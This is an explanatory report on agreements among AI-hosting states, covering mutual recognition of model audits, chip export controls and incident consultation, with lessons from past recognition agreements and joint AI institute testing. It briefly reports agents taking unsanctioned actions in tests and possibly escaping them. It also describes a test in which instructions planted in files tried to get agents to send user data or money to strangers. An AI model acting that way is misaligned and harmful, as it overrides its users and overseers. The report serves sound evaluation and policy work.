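# Agreements among states that host advanced AI: recognising each other's audits, coordinating chip export controls and consulting on incidents

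## What would these agreements cover, and which states matter?

Agreements among states that host advanced AI would have governments rely on each other's checks of powerful AI models, align their export controls on AI chips, and consult one another when an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm. As of December 2026, only parts of such agreements exist. Suppose a company trains a large model in France, on chips that Nvidia designed in California and a factory in Taiwan made, and then sells access to it in France, the United States and Taiwan. Each government wants to know whether the model could help someone make a weapon or break into a hospital's computers. If each runs its own tests, the testing could cost three times as much and may produce three different answers. If only one runs them, the others will trust the result only if they know how the tester worked. The French government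 can summon the company, while the American government can stop the next shipment of chips. If someone misuses the model in Taiwan, the officials who notice first may not know whom to call in Paris.

### The terms

An AI-hosting state is a state, or the EU, whose territory holds frontier AI developers, large AI data centres or key parts of the chip supply chain. The Netherlands qualifies because of a single company that makes chip-printing machines, and Malaysia because of its data centres.

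A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model near the highest capability available at the time, such as the newest flagship from OpenAI or Google. Laws need a more precise definition, and California's Senate Bill 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 computing operations in training (a one followed by 26 zeros). *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) used that threshold to decide which countries host a frontier developer. It did not count France or Canada, because their best-known developers, Mistral AI and Cohere, train and release general-purpose models with less computing power, according to published estimates. Any fixed threshold becomes outdated as computing gets cheaper. The EU's AI Act defines the wider class of general-purpose models by the range of tasks a model can competently perform.

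An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, a tester might give a model fifty exercises in breaking into a practice network and count how many it completes. An audit is an independent check of a developer's claims, systems and practices against a standard, and may include evaluations. If a developer claims that only twenty employees can access the files that make up its model, an auditor asks for the access logs.

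Two countries that both want to know whether a model gives useful help with making a pathogen could use mutual recognition, harmonisation or equivalence. Under mutual recognition, each accepts specified results or certificates produced under the other's system, so a report from an approved laboratory in one country counts in the other. Under harmonisation, both adopt the same rules or test methods, such as one set of questions and one pass mark. Equivalence is a finding that another state's different rules achieve the same level of protection. One country might conclude that the other's week of probing by biologists protects the public as well as its own automated test does.

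An export control is a legal requirement to get government permission, called a licence, before sending listed goods, software or technology abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and two other countries, with some exceptions, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight.

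A plurilateral agreement is an agreement among a limited group of states, which may or may not be open to others. In November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration, on the security of AI supply chains, with nine partners: Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. VOA reported that all of them take part in Pax Silica, a US-led supply-chain initiative.

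### Who hosts what

The United States and China build most of the leading models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 95 notable models from 2025 and traced 50 to the United States, 30 to China, 5 to South Korea, and one each to Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together released 42 of them. These figures are rough, because researchers pick the list by hand and count a model for every country where one of its authors works. "Notable" is also a looser test than "frontier", and almost all frontier models come from the United States and China.

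Computing power is distributed even more unevenly. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips that China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18% or so. An older Epoch AI count, of known chip clusters in May 2025, gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15%, with marginal shares for Germany, Japan and France. The two methods give similar American shares, but the Chinese share is less certain, partly because of smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's total, though the range is very wide.

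AI chips may be located outside their owner's home country. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* attributes about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 to five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) and just over 5% to Chinese companies. Washington could therefore reach more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power through five companies, including chips located abroad.

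The number of data centres in a country is an imperfect guide to which states matter. Stanford HAI lists 529 in Germany and 449 in China, but Computer Weekly's *IDCA datacentres report* gives China 8.5 gigawatts of electrical capacity and Germany 5.5. The United States has 29.2, Britain 2 and Japan 1.7. These figures cover all data centres, most of which are not specialised for AI. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) uses Epoch's data and places three of the sixty largest AI sites in China. But the sites on that list hold only about 27% of the world's AI computing power, so an inspector who worked from it would miss most of the total.

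The chips themselves come from a chain of companies with very few links.

- Design is mostly American. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, Stanford HAI reports, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. China's Huawei is the main outsider. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory.
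- Fabrication is Taiwanese. TSMC makes virtually every leading AI chip. Its share of all contract chipmaking, which includes chips for phones and laptops, reached 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) gives the next two as Samsung with 5.9% and China's SMIC with 5.4%. A TSMC expansion in the United States began to operate in 2025, so the dependence on the island itself may ease a little.
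- Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses for its most advanced chips. Nikon and Canon, both Japanese, make older types.
- High-bandwidth memory sits beside the processor and feeds it data fast enough to keep it busy. SK hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and the American firm Micron are the leading makers. The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) gives shares for the whole class of memory to which it belongs: Samsung 38%, SK hynix 29%, Micron 21% and China's CXMT 9%. CXMT's share of high-bandwidth memory alone is probably lower, since the market tracker behind those figures projects that CXMT could lose ground as the Korean makers begin to ship the newest generation.

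The distribution of AI computing capacity among states will change quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that new capacity doubles every nine months, so purchases over the next two years will add more than exists today. The Federal Reserve (2026) expected the United States to keep its lead but noted large plans in Asia and the Middle East, and the Carnegie Endowment describes Gulf states offering energy and capital to attract developers. The chip supply chain should change more slowly, since each stage depends on decades of experience and very expensive equipment.

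### What each component is for, and whom it needs

Such concentration makes a small agreement plausible. The United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Britain and the EU, which includes the Netherlands, would cover nearly all frontier development, well over four-fifths of the computing power and almost the whole chip supply chain. But audit recognition, export controls and incident consultation do not need the same members.

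Mutual recognition of evaluations and audits is meant to let one careful check serve several governments, and it would inform governments that have no other way to get the results. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions, mostly states that host no frontier developer, and found that none outside the EU legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. Mutual recognition needs the states where developers are based, because the host government has the most legal power over a company before it releases a model. That power matters more when the company publishes the model's files for anyone to download, since no government can recall the copies. Stanford HAI found that unrestricted release of this kind was the second most common type of release in 2025. Mutual recognition also needs the EU, whose law sets requirements that a foreign audit could help meet. It would benefit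 from including Britain, mainly because of UK AISI, the government institute that tests frontier models. There would be little left to recognise without the United States, and the scheme would miss roughly a third of notable models without China.

Aligning chip export controls is meant to stop a buyer refused by one country from buying in another. Such a scheme would be weaker without Taiwan, the Netherlands or South Korea, because each hosts a step in the chip supply chain that nobody else can replace within a few years. The scheme does not need China, which is the target of the present controls, though leaving China out limits what else it will agree to. South Korea and Japan signed the San Francisco Declaration, but Taiwan, the Netherlands and the EU did not, so the declaration lacks the home governments of TSMC and ASML.

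States that only house data centres also matter to chip controls, and more than their share of computing power suggests. Chips can still leak through a country such as Malaysia even if Washington, Taipei and The Hague all enforce a control perfectly. On 1 December 2026 Malaysia's trade minister told his parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He had asked Washington for a list of buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Malaysian rules do not require data centres to name their end users. Industry sources in The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market.

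Consulting on incidents is meant to help states respond quickly and avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) have already taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests, according to accounts that UK AISI and two frontier developers each published in July 2026. Schwab and colleagues note that UK AISI recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. An agent that escapes a test in one country can do damage in any other, so membership should be wide, and joining requires only a named official, a telephone line and a promise to answer it. The United States and China are the most important pair, since each has the strongest reasons to suspect the other. They discussed an emergency mechanism in September 2026, but it was not yet working when their leaders prepared to meet in November.

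### More than a statement, less than a world treaty

"Medium-term" here means within the next several years, and more ambitious than today's statements of intent but less ambitious than a world treaty. In the current statements, governments affirm that they will cooperate but don't specify what anyone must do. A world treaty would have its own agency and inspectors, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency. A medium-term agreement would settle working details among a limited group of states: which test results count, which bodies may produce them, which chips need an export licence in every member state, who contacts whom after an incident and how soon, and when a state may stop trusting a partner's results.

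Some analysts doubt that even this much is within reach. Schwab and colleagues report a Chatham House argument that global coordination is blocked as long as private firms hold the data on what models can do, great-power rivalry rules out binding commitments and institutions lack enforcement power, and that only a cross-border AI crisis would make it possible. They also cite the analyst Anton Leicht, who argues that international instruments cannot bind a US government that treats control over its own AI industry as a strategic imperative. Both are strong objections to the world treaty. They are weaker objections to two institutes exchanging test reports, which binds nobody's industry. Private control of data would still limit that exchange, because an institute can share only what companies have shown it.

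These agreements commonly take one of four legal forms. The form affects how quickly states can conclude an agreement and how far they can rely on it.

A formal treaty binds its parties under international law. To join one, the US president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, which is slow and often impossible to get. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, open for signature since 2024, is a treaty.

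In US law, an executive agreement is an international agreement that the president concludes without the Senate's two-thirds vote, either on his own authority or under an act of Congress. It binds the United States towards other states just as a treaty does, but it may change little in domestic law if it rests on the president's authority alone.

A memorandum of understanding records what ministries or agencies intend to do together. It is usually not legally binding, though that depends on its wording rather than its title. In April 2024, the American and British governments signed one on testing AI models.

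A political declaration, such as the San Francisco Declaration, is a public promise with no legal force. States can agree on one in weeks, and a signatory that ignores it risks embarrassment and may lose the goodwill of the others.

A memorandum would probably be enough for incident consultation, where the parties mostly need contacts and procedures. Governments can coordinate chip controls through parallel national rules, without a common text. Recognising audits is harder. For a foreign audit to satisfy a duty under the EU's AI Act, the EU would have to give the result legal effect, which a memorandum between two testing institutes cannot do. Taiwan, where nearly every leading AI chip is made, is hard to include under any of these forms because most governments do not recognise it as a state and deal with it through unofficial offices. It would most likely take part through those offices,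 or through export rules of its own that match its partners'.

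## How do states recognise each other's tests in other industries?

Governments have accepted one another's tests of chemicals, radio equipment and medicine factories for decades, often under a mutual recognition agreement, or MRA. In *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016) counted more than 130 MRAs worldwide. Under a typical MRA, each country keeps its own rules and lets the other's laboratories test against them. For example, a laboratory in Munich can test a radio against American requirements, and the American regulator accepts its certificate without repeating the tests. Countries much more rarely accept goods made to another country's rules. Correia de Brito and colleagues found only two cases, the EU's internal market and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand, and both depend on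 unusually close economic ties and shared institutions.

World trade law leaves each government to judge foreign tests for itself. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to treat foreign goods no worse than their own when they test and certify them. Under Article 6, members must also accept foreign test results whenever possible, even if the foreign procedure differs from theirs, if they are satisfied that it gives equivalent assurance. Before accepting results, they can consult the exporting country about whether its laboratories are competent, and accreditation to international guidelines counts as evidence. A government that remains unsatisfied may keep testing every import itself. The WTO agreement also encourages members to negotiate mutual recognition agreements (MRAs), according to the preamble of the *Agreement on Mutual Recognition between the European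 Community and the United States* (1998). The WTO agreement applies only to goods, so it may not cover an AI model that a company offers as an online service.

### The parts of an agreement

Other governments copied the 1998 mutual recognition agreement (MRA) between the EU and the United States, so its text is a good guide to how MRAs work. Its general rules apply to six annexes, one for each type of product. Each annex lists the laws and products it covers and the procedures whose results the other side must accept. The telecoms annex, for example, lists data connections by speed. Neither side has to accept the other's technical standards.

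Each government then designates laboratories and certifiers on its own territory. The American authorities might propose a laboratory in Ohio that can test phones against European rules. The EU has 60 days to confirm or object. If it objects with documented evidence that the laboratory is not competent, the laboratory stays off the list, though the two sides can check it and the Americans can propose it again. Article 39 of the EU's AI Act allows for foreign testing bodies of this kind.

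Accreditation gives a government some reason to trust a laboratory it has never visited. An accreditation body checks the laboratory's staff, equipment and records against an international standard and confirms which tests the laboratory is competent to perform. Accreditation bodies also review each other through international networks. The EU and Canada went furthest with this approach in their trade agreement, CETA. Under CETA, accreditation to shared international standards replaces the slow process of governments approving each laboratory, as Correia de Brito and colleagues explain.

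In a peer assessment, experts from one member state examine how another's testing system works in practice. *Operating Procedures* (2004) describes the process for the CCRA, a recognition scheme for IT security. The team reads the national scheme's documents, then spends two weeks on site. It reviews at least two real evaluations and can interview the people who certified them.

The EU and the United States also agreed on trial periods, from 18 months for leisure boats to three years for medicines and medical devices. During the two-year telecoms trial, each side had to evaluate the other's test reports and tell applicants exactly what was missing. After the trial, regulators were supposed to recognise a listed laboratory's results "without any further conformity assessment".

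A joint committee oversees the agreement. Each side has one vote, and every decision needs both. If the two sides disagree about a new laboratory, it stays off the list. If one side challenges a laboratory already on the list, and two ten-day rounds of talks bring no decision, the laboratory loses its status at the challenger's request. Either side can therefore stop relying on a laboratory within about three weeks.

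The agreement also has safeguard clauses. If a product may endanger people, a regulator can recall it or ban its import at once, even if it has a valid certificate. The regulator must give the other side its reasons within fifteen days. A government can suspend its obligations under a whole annex, for example if the other side no longer has authorities capable of applying it. It can also leave the agreement with six months' notice.

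### Chemicals: shared methods, separate decisions

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, has required its members to accept each other's chemical safety studies since 1981, under a system called Mutual Acceptance of Data. A government must accept another member's study if the laboratory followed the OECD's Test Guidelines and its principles of Good Laboratory Practice, according to the OECD's *Chemical Safety and Biosafety Progress Report* (2021). The rule covers only non-clinical studies, so it excludes trials on human patients.

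Suppose a company wants to sell a new weedkiller in Japan and Germany. The OECD's Test Guidelines set out how to measure whether it poisons fish. OECD's *Testing of chemicals* explains that Good Laboratory Practice covers how the laboratory is run, including the layout of rooms, the calibration of equipment and the archiving of results. If a Japanese laboratory meets both standards, German officials cannot demand a repeat of the study just because it was done abroad. They can still refuse to allow the weedkiller if they conclude that it is too dangerous, because participating governments have to accept each other's data but not each other's regulatory decisions.

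Each country monitors its own laboratories, and a further OECD decision, in 1989, set the framework for countries to recognise each other's monitoring. Countries outside the OECD have been able to join since 1997. They start as provisional members and gain full status once their monitoring programme passes an OECD evaluation. Seven have gained full status: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand. China is not among them. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell wrote in an undated note that China was reportedly discussing provisional membership, but that this could conflict with its requirement that certain toxicity studies take place in China.

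The OECD puts the savings at about €309 million a year by its own estimate, and says the system also reduces animal testing. It attributes the figure to Mutual Acceptance of Data in one place and to its chemical-safety tools as a whole in another, so it is unclear what the figure covers. Forty-five countries now accept each other's studies, including several that differ widely in wealth and politics.

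### IT security: recognition at the lower levels

The Common Criteria are an international standard for testing the security of IT products such as firewalls and smart cards. A manufacturer states what its product protects against, a licensed laboratory tests that claim, and a national certification body checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), other members recognise the certificate.

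The CCRA has two kinds of member. Certificate-authorising members run their own certification bodies and issue certificates, while certificate-consuming members only agree to recognise them, according to Common Criteria India's *International Partners*. Germany's cybersecurity agency issues certificates and recognises those of France, India, Japan, South Korea, the United States and others, according to BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*. CCRA's *News and Events* (2025) reports that Cyprus joined as a consuming member in August 2025, bringing the total to 36 members. As a consuming member, a small state can use the results of expensive testing without building its own laboratories, but it has no certificates to offer in return.

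The standard has seven levels of assurance, and members only have to recognise certificates up to level 2, according to Corsec's *Two New Countries Join CCRA*. The limit used to be higher. At level 2, a laboratory studies the product's design in outline, tests its functions and searches for fairly simple weaknesses. At higher levels it also examines source code and tries more difficult attacks, and level 7 requires formal, mathematical methods. Results at those levels depend more on the testers' skill and on how much the manufacturer shows them, so two laboratories are more likely to disagree, and a government that sees only the certificate has little way to tell which was right. Governments also care most about the products that need the higher levels, such as those that protect state secrets, and are less willing to let a foreign agency vouch for them.

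Members have tried to make evaluations easier to compare by having international groups of experts write shared requirements for particular types of product. The arrangement is still fairly weak. The CCRA provides that members "should" recognise certificates, and it lets them decline where national law requires it. *IEC 15408*, a copy of an encyclopedia article, reports critics' complaints that no permanent staff monitor whether members comply. The EU now has its own certification scheme based on the same criteria, and the Swedish certification body, CSEC, has published procedures for running it alongside the CCRA.

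### The 1998 EU-US agreement

The EU and the United States tried to cover six very different industries at once in a single agreement, and half of its annexes never worked as planned.

| Annex | What happened |
|---|---|
| Telecoms equipment | In operation since December 2000 |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with each other) | In operation since December 2000 |
| Leisure boats | In operation from June 2000 until 2006 |
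| Electrical safety | Never in operation; the EU suspended it in January 2003 |
| Inspections of medicine factories | Stalled until 2017; complete for human medicines since July 2019 |
| Medical devices | Defunct since 2003 |

Correia de Brito and colleagues found that the two annexes that lasted covered only about a fifth of the trade the agreement was meant to help. Telecoms succeeded partly because manufacturers around the world were already moving to the same international standards. Parts and finished products also cross borders many times, so manufacturers had a strong interest in avoiding delays. By June 2001 the United States had designated 23 laboratories for telecoms and 43 for electromagnetic compatibility. The EU-US Joint Committee's *Decision No 62/2018 of the Joint Committee* (2018) shows that the two sides were still adding laboratories that year.

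The electrical safety annex failed because OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, would not rely on European checks. In the EU, manufacturers could declare for themselves that a low-voltage appliance was safe. In the United States, OSHA required many products used at work to be certified by a laboratory it had approved. Under the annex, OSHA was supposed to rely on European authorities to visit European laboratories, but it insisted on making the visits itself and, from October 2000, charged for its reviews. It also rejected applications that it considered incomplete or that were not in English. Correia de Brito and colleagues suggest that a committee whose members wanted to cooperate could have fixed such problems. They also report that American electrical manufacturers opposed the annex because OSHA's certification protected them from foreign competitors.

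In January 2003 the EU suspended its obligations under the annex, giving OSHA's refusal to rely on European assessments as a reason (Council of the European Union, *Council Decision of 21 January 2003 suspending the Community obligations*, 2003). Correia de Brito and colleagues wrongly write that nobody ever suspended the annex. The EU later argued that the American laboratory system was a trade barrier and asked OSHA to accept manufacturers' own declarations of conformity. OSHA's *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2008) invited public comment on the proposal, but the agency kept its system.

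The dispute also put the telecoms annex at risk, because that annex's trial period could end only once enough laboratories had been accepted under the electrical safety annex. The two sides started telecoms recognition anyway, but a government that read the text more strictly could have used this condition to block it.

For medicines, the 1998 annex required each side to find that the other's regulatory system was equivalent to its own. The FDA, the American medicines regulator, therefore had to study EU law as well as each member state's legislation and practice, and it complained that it had received too little money for the work. It also wanted European officials to take part in joint training and inspections. The sides never completed these steps, though their inspectors kept working together in pilot projects.

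In 2017 the United States and the EU amended the annex to their mutual recognition agreement, and the FDA began to confirm European authorities a few at a time. It started with seven, including those of France and Italy, and finished with Slovakia in July 2019, 21 years after the agreement was signed, according to EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026). The annex covers factory inspections, not approval of medicines, and leaves out human vaccines for now. Each side may still inspect in the other's territory at any time, but European regulators no longer repeat FDA inspections in the United States. Since October 2025 they may also choose to rely on FDA inspections in other countries. In May 2026 the FDA completed its assessments for veterinary medicines.

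The medical devices annex did not recover, even with two extra years of trial. The EU let manufacturers of low-risk devices declare compliance themselves, while the FDA certified all of them, and the two sides classified risks somewhat differently. The leisure boat annex was easy to agree on, but few companies needed it. American boat builders already had European certifiers they trusted, and only one American certifier applied to take part. The annex fell out of use after the EU added noise and emissions rules that it did not cover.

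Trade negotiators put together the six annexes so that each side would gain something, but several of the regulators who had to carry them out had not wanted them. According to a study that Correia de Brito and colleagues cite, an FDA official said the agency would not compromise its health mission to improve the trade balance.

### The Boeing 737 MAX: when the first check is wrong

Aviation regulators often accept much of another country's certification of an aircraft instead of repeating it. The FAA, the American regulator, approved the design of the 737 MAX in 2017 (Insurance Journal, 2019), and regulators elsewhere relied heavily on its work. One of the aircraft crashed near Jakarta on 29 October 2018 and another near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 (FAA, *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, 2022), killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, software called MCAS had pushed the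 aircraft's nose down. The safety issues listed in the FAA's summary of its own review (2022) include MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its ability to issue its command repeatedly.

The FAA then set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of technical experts from its own staff, NASA and the aviation regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Europe and other countries. The panel's findings are in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). According to Insurance Journal, the panel found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the aircraft and that they did not know enough about MCAS. The FAA had delegated some of the approval work to Boeing employees, and AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that the panel found signs that the company had put "undue pressures" on them. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737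 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) adds that Boeing had not briefed regulators adequately about MCAS.

A foreign regulator that accepted the American certificate was therefore relying on the FAA, on Boeing employees acting for the FAA, and on what Boeing had told them both. Its own staff could not see how little attention MCAS had received. When one country checks a product and forty accept the result, a mistake in the check affects all forty. If each had done its own check, some might have noticed the problem, but they would all still have depended on information from Boeing. A second check protects most when the second team can examine the product directly.

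TACD's *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001) set out consumer groups' warnings about part of this problem: recognition can move authority to foreign agencies or private bodies that are less accountable to the public in the importing country. Correia de Brito and colleagues consider accountability a minor problem for MRAs, because each country keeps its own rules and safety goals. The 737 MAX case suggests that they are too optimistic. Other countries had kept their goals but knew little about whether the people doing the checks were meeting them. International aviation and finance bodies try to reduce this risk by assessing how well countries supervise an industry.

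The regulators had kept the power to act alone. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, and the EU followed on 12 March. The United States, whose regulator had issued the original certificate, did not ground it until 13 March.

### What separated the successes from the failures

Recognition seems to depend most on a shared test method. Chemical laboratories in 45 countries follow the same guidelines, and telecoms manufacturers were moving to common standards before recognition began. In 2004 the EU and the United States concluded a mutual recognition agreement (MRA) on marine equipment, which covers some 49 types of product. They had little difficulty because both already applied the rules of the International Maritime Organisation. Correia de Brito and colleagues report that the European Commission reviewed its experience that year and decided that MRAs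 between countries with different rules were not worth pursuing further.

The agency that has to rely on the foreign result must also want the agreement and have the staff to run it. The Commission concluded that a political deal guarantees nothing if an independent agency has to carry it out. OSHA is the clearest example. The medicines annex, by contrast, started to work once the FDA could examine each European authority and refuse those that were not ready. Those examinations took years and many inspectors. Japan found MRAs so costly to run that it turned to approving foreign laboratories on its own, without asking for anything in return.

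Recognition also works better when its scope is narrow. Governments have accepted each other's laboratory data and factory inspections, but have been much less willing to accept each other's decisions on whether a chemical or a medicine may be sold. A narrow and simple agreement can still fail if companies have no use for it, as the one on leisure boats did.

Even a successful MRA may save less than its supporters expect. Correia de Brito and colleagues cite estimates that differences in regulation still added roughly 19% to 23% to the cost of transatlantic trade in telecoms equipment, where the MRA worked, but about 6.5% for electrical goods, where it failed. The industries differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show the telecoms agreement was useless. But it suggests that companies lose more from meeting two sets of rules than from being tested twice, and a traditional MRA leaves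 both sets of rules in place.

American and European aviation regulators had similar rules, long experience of each other and a strong interest in making recognition work, but these conditions did not prevent the 737 MAX's problems from spreading. The European regulators needed to know more about how the FAA had done this particular check. Peer assessments like the CCRA's, in which visiting assessors can examine real evaluations, would come closer to providing that information than accreditation alone.

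The age of the industry also matters, because regulators in an established field have often used their own methods for decades and find them hard to change. Correia de Brito and colleagues therefore recommend that governments in newer fields agree on common standards while positions are still flexible, and negotiate recognition afterwards.

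## Do two institutes testing the same AI model get the same result?

Two government institutes that test the same AI model can get results far enough apart to change a regulator's decision. In late 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers gave one model the same reading test and scored it between 73 and 83 out of 100. They later traced the gap to differences in how each institute had prompted the model. So far, governments have agreed on only a small part of a common test method.

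### The 2024 pilot

Most of the evidence comes from a network of government testing bodies that first met in San Francisco in November 2024. It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In late 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) and narrowed its work to the science of testing. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members, which do not include China: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

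The network has published three joint testing exercises. Newer models have long overtaken the ones tested, so the scores are useful as evidence about testing methods but not about what AI can do today.

In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta lets anyone download. They used public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They knew that two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to distinguish between good models, but they wanted to learn how to test jointly (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

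One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of grade-school maths problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight. Singapore's score was still more than six points lower than the American one. The institutes then shared their code and the model's answers, and found that the gap had two causes. Their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning. The model loses marks if the program misses a correct answer, or if it reaches the length limit before giving one. After the fix, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%.

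The other benchmark, SQuAD 2.0, tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer, so a model that invents answers loses points.

| Institute | GSM8K (%) | SQuAD 2.0 (%) | How it prompted the model on SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 94.8 | 73.3 | Basic instructions, no examples |
| Singapore | 89.9, then 96.2 | 77.5 | Basic instructions, four examples |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 | Detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning, no examples |

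On SQuAD 2.0, the scores were 9.4 points apart, and there was no bug to repair. The Americans had spent more time improving their prompt, which is the text that tells the model what to do. Chance does not explain the gap, since the British margin of error was 0.4 points and the American 0.3. These margins show only how much a result might vary under the same method.

Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model that scored 80 or more on this test. Llama would need them under the American result of 82.7, but not under the British result of 73.3 or the Singaporean result of 77.5. If the three states recognised each other's results, the developer would have a strong incentive to have its model tested in Britain, and the institute that worked least on its prompt would in effect set the rule for all three. If the test measured a dangerous ability, a score that was too low would also be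 more harmful than one that was too high, because a criminal with a good prompt would get the performance that the Americans measured.

Testers call this effort elicitation. It covers the prompting, tools and other work used to bring out a model's full ability. The pilot suggests that states can remove some differences by comparing code, as they did on GSM8K. To deal with differences in elicitation, they need to decide how much effort each institute must make.

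The American institute also ran a third benchmark in fourteen languages, and the model did far better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. But the worked examples were all in English, which may have widened the gap.

### Languages and graders

The second exercise, in February 2025, looked at languages more closely. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) reviewed the records of all three exercises for *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* and report that Singapore's institute tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages with more than 6,000 translated prompts. A third AI model graded the answers, and people then checked its grades.

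The AI grader and the human graders disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). In Kiswahili, the two tested models' results differed by up to 31 percentage points. The models also sometimes gave a disclaimer and then part of the harmful instructions. A grader who gave too much weight to the disclaimer would record a refusal. So the Kenyan government can learn little about how a model behaves in Kiswahili from a certificate based on English tests, and an automated grader that works well in English may not reveal the problem.

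Grading became harder in the third exercise, in July 2025, which tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and one on cybersecurity. All ten members except the United States took part.

In the fraud and leaks strand, two agents each attempted 156 tasks in English and eight other languages. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but the agent had to read a file or web page containing a planted instruction to send the user's data or money to a stranger. The larger agent behaved safely in 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one in 23%.

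Two AI models and the human graders assessed the same behaviour. Depending on the language, one model disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. Both did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. They were usually more lenient than the humans, but in Mandarin they were stricter. In one task, an agent was told to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the AI graders classed the request as innocent. The human graders also sometimes disagreed with each other, for example on whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

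A model could also appear safe because it lacks skill. The Canadian team found that agents often started a harmful task in Farsi but completed only part of it, because they could not operate the translated tools. The team expected models to become less safe in Farsi as they improved in the language. A government that relied on the 2025 result might therefore trust the next version of the same model too much. The figures are also rough, because each comes from a single run and a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks.

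### Which settings changed the score

The cybersecurity strand came closer to a controlled experiment. The British, Australian and EU testers gave two openly available models two sets of hacking exercises, Intercode (79 exercises) and Cybench (40 harder ones), in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text. They allowed ten attempts at each exercise and changed one setting at a time.

The choice of benchmark affected the results most. Under one set of conditions, the stronger model succeeded in about two-thirds of its attempts on Intercode and about a tenth on Cybench. Readers therefore learn very little from a report that a model "passed the cyber test" unless it names the test.

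Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, affected only one of the two models. That model's average score on Intercode fell by about 39% from the lowest temperature to the highest. Seah and colleagues call it Model E in their detailed results but Model F in their summary, apparently by mistake. They suggest that the other model was less sensitive because additional settings limited its randomness. Two institutes could therefore use the same temperature and still run the same model under different conditions.

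Other changes made little difference. Doubling the limit on tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, produced almost no extra successes. Rewording the prompt had no significant effect, and when testers removed one of the agents' tools, the agents usually found a way to work without it. Prompting mattered a great deal in the 2024 pilot, but the two results may be compatible because the 2025 testers used different models and tasks and tried only two alternative prompts in the main comparison. Seah and colleagues warn that a more capable model might make better use of a higher token limit, and they recommend short trials with each new model to find suitable settings before the full test.

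Results also varied from one attempt to the next, even when nothing had changed. On 45 of the 79 Intercode exercises, one model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, and the other model did so on 39. An institute that tried each exercise once could easily have recorded a failure where another recorded a success. Repeating the exercises made the results steadier, but the improvement levelled off after about five attempts.

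Two institutes can also summarise the same attempts differently. If a model solves an exercise in three attempts out of ten, one institute might report a success rate of 30%, while another counts the exercise as solved because the model succeeded at least once. Both are correct, but the success rate is a better measure of how reliable the model is at work, while the second method better reflects the danger from an attacker who can keep trying.

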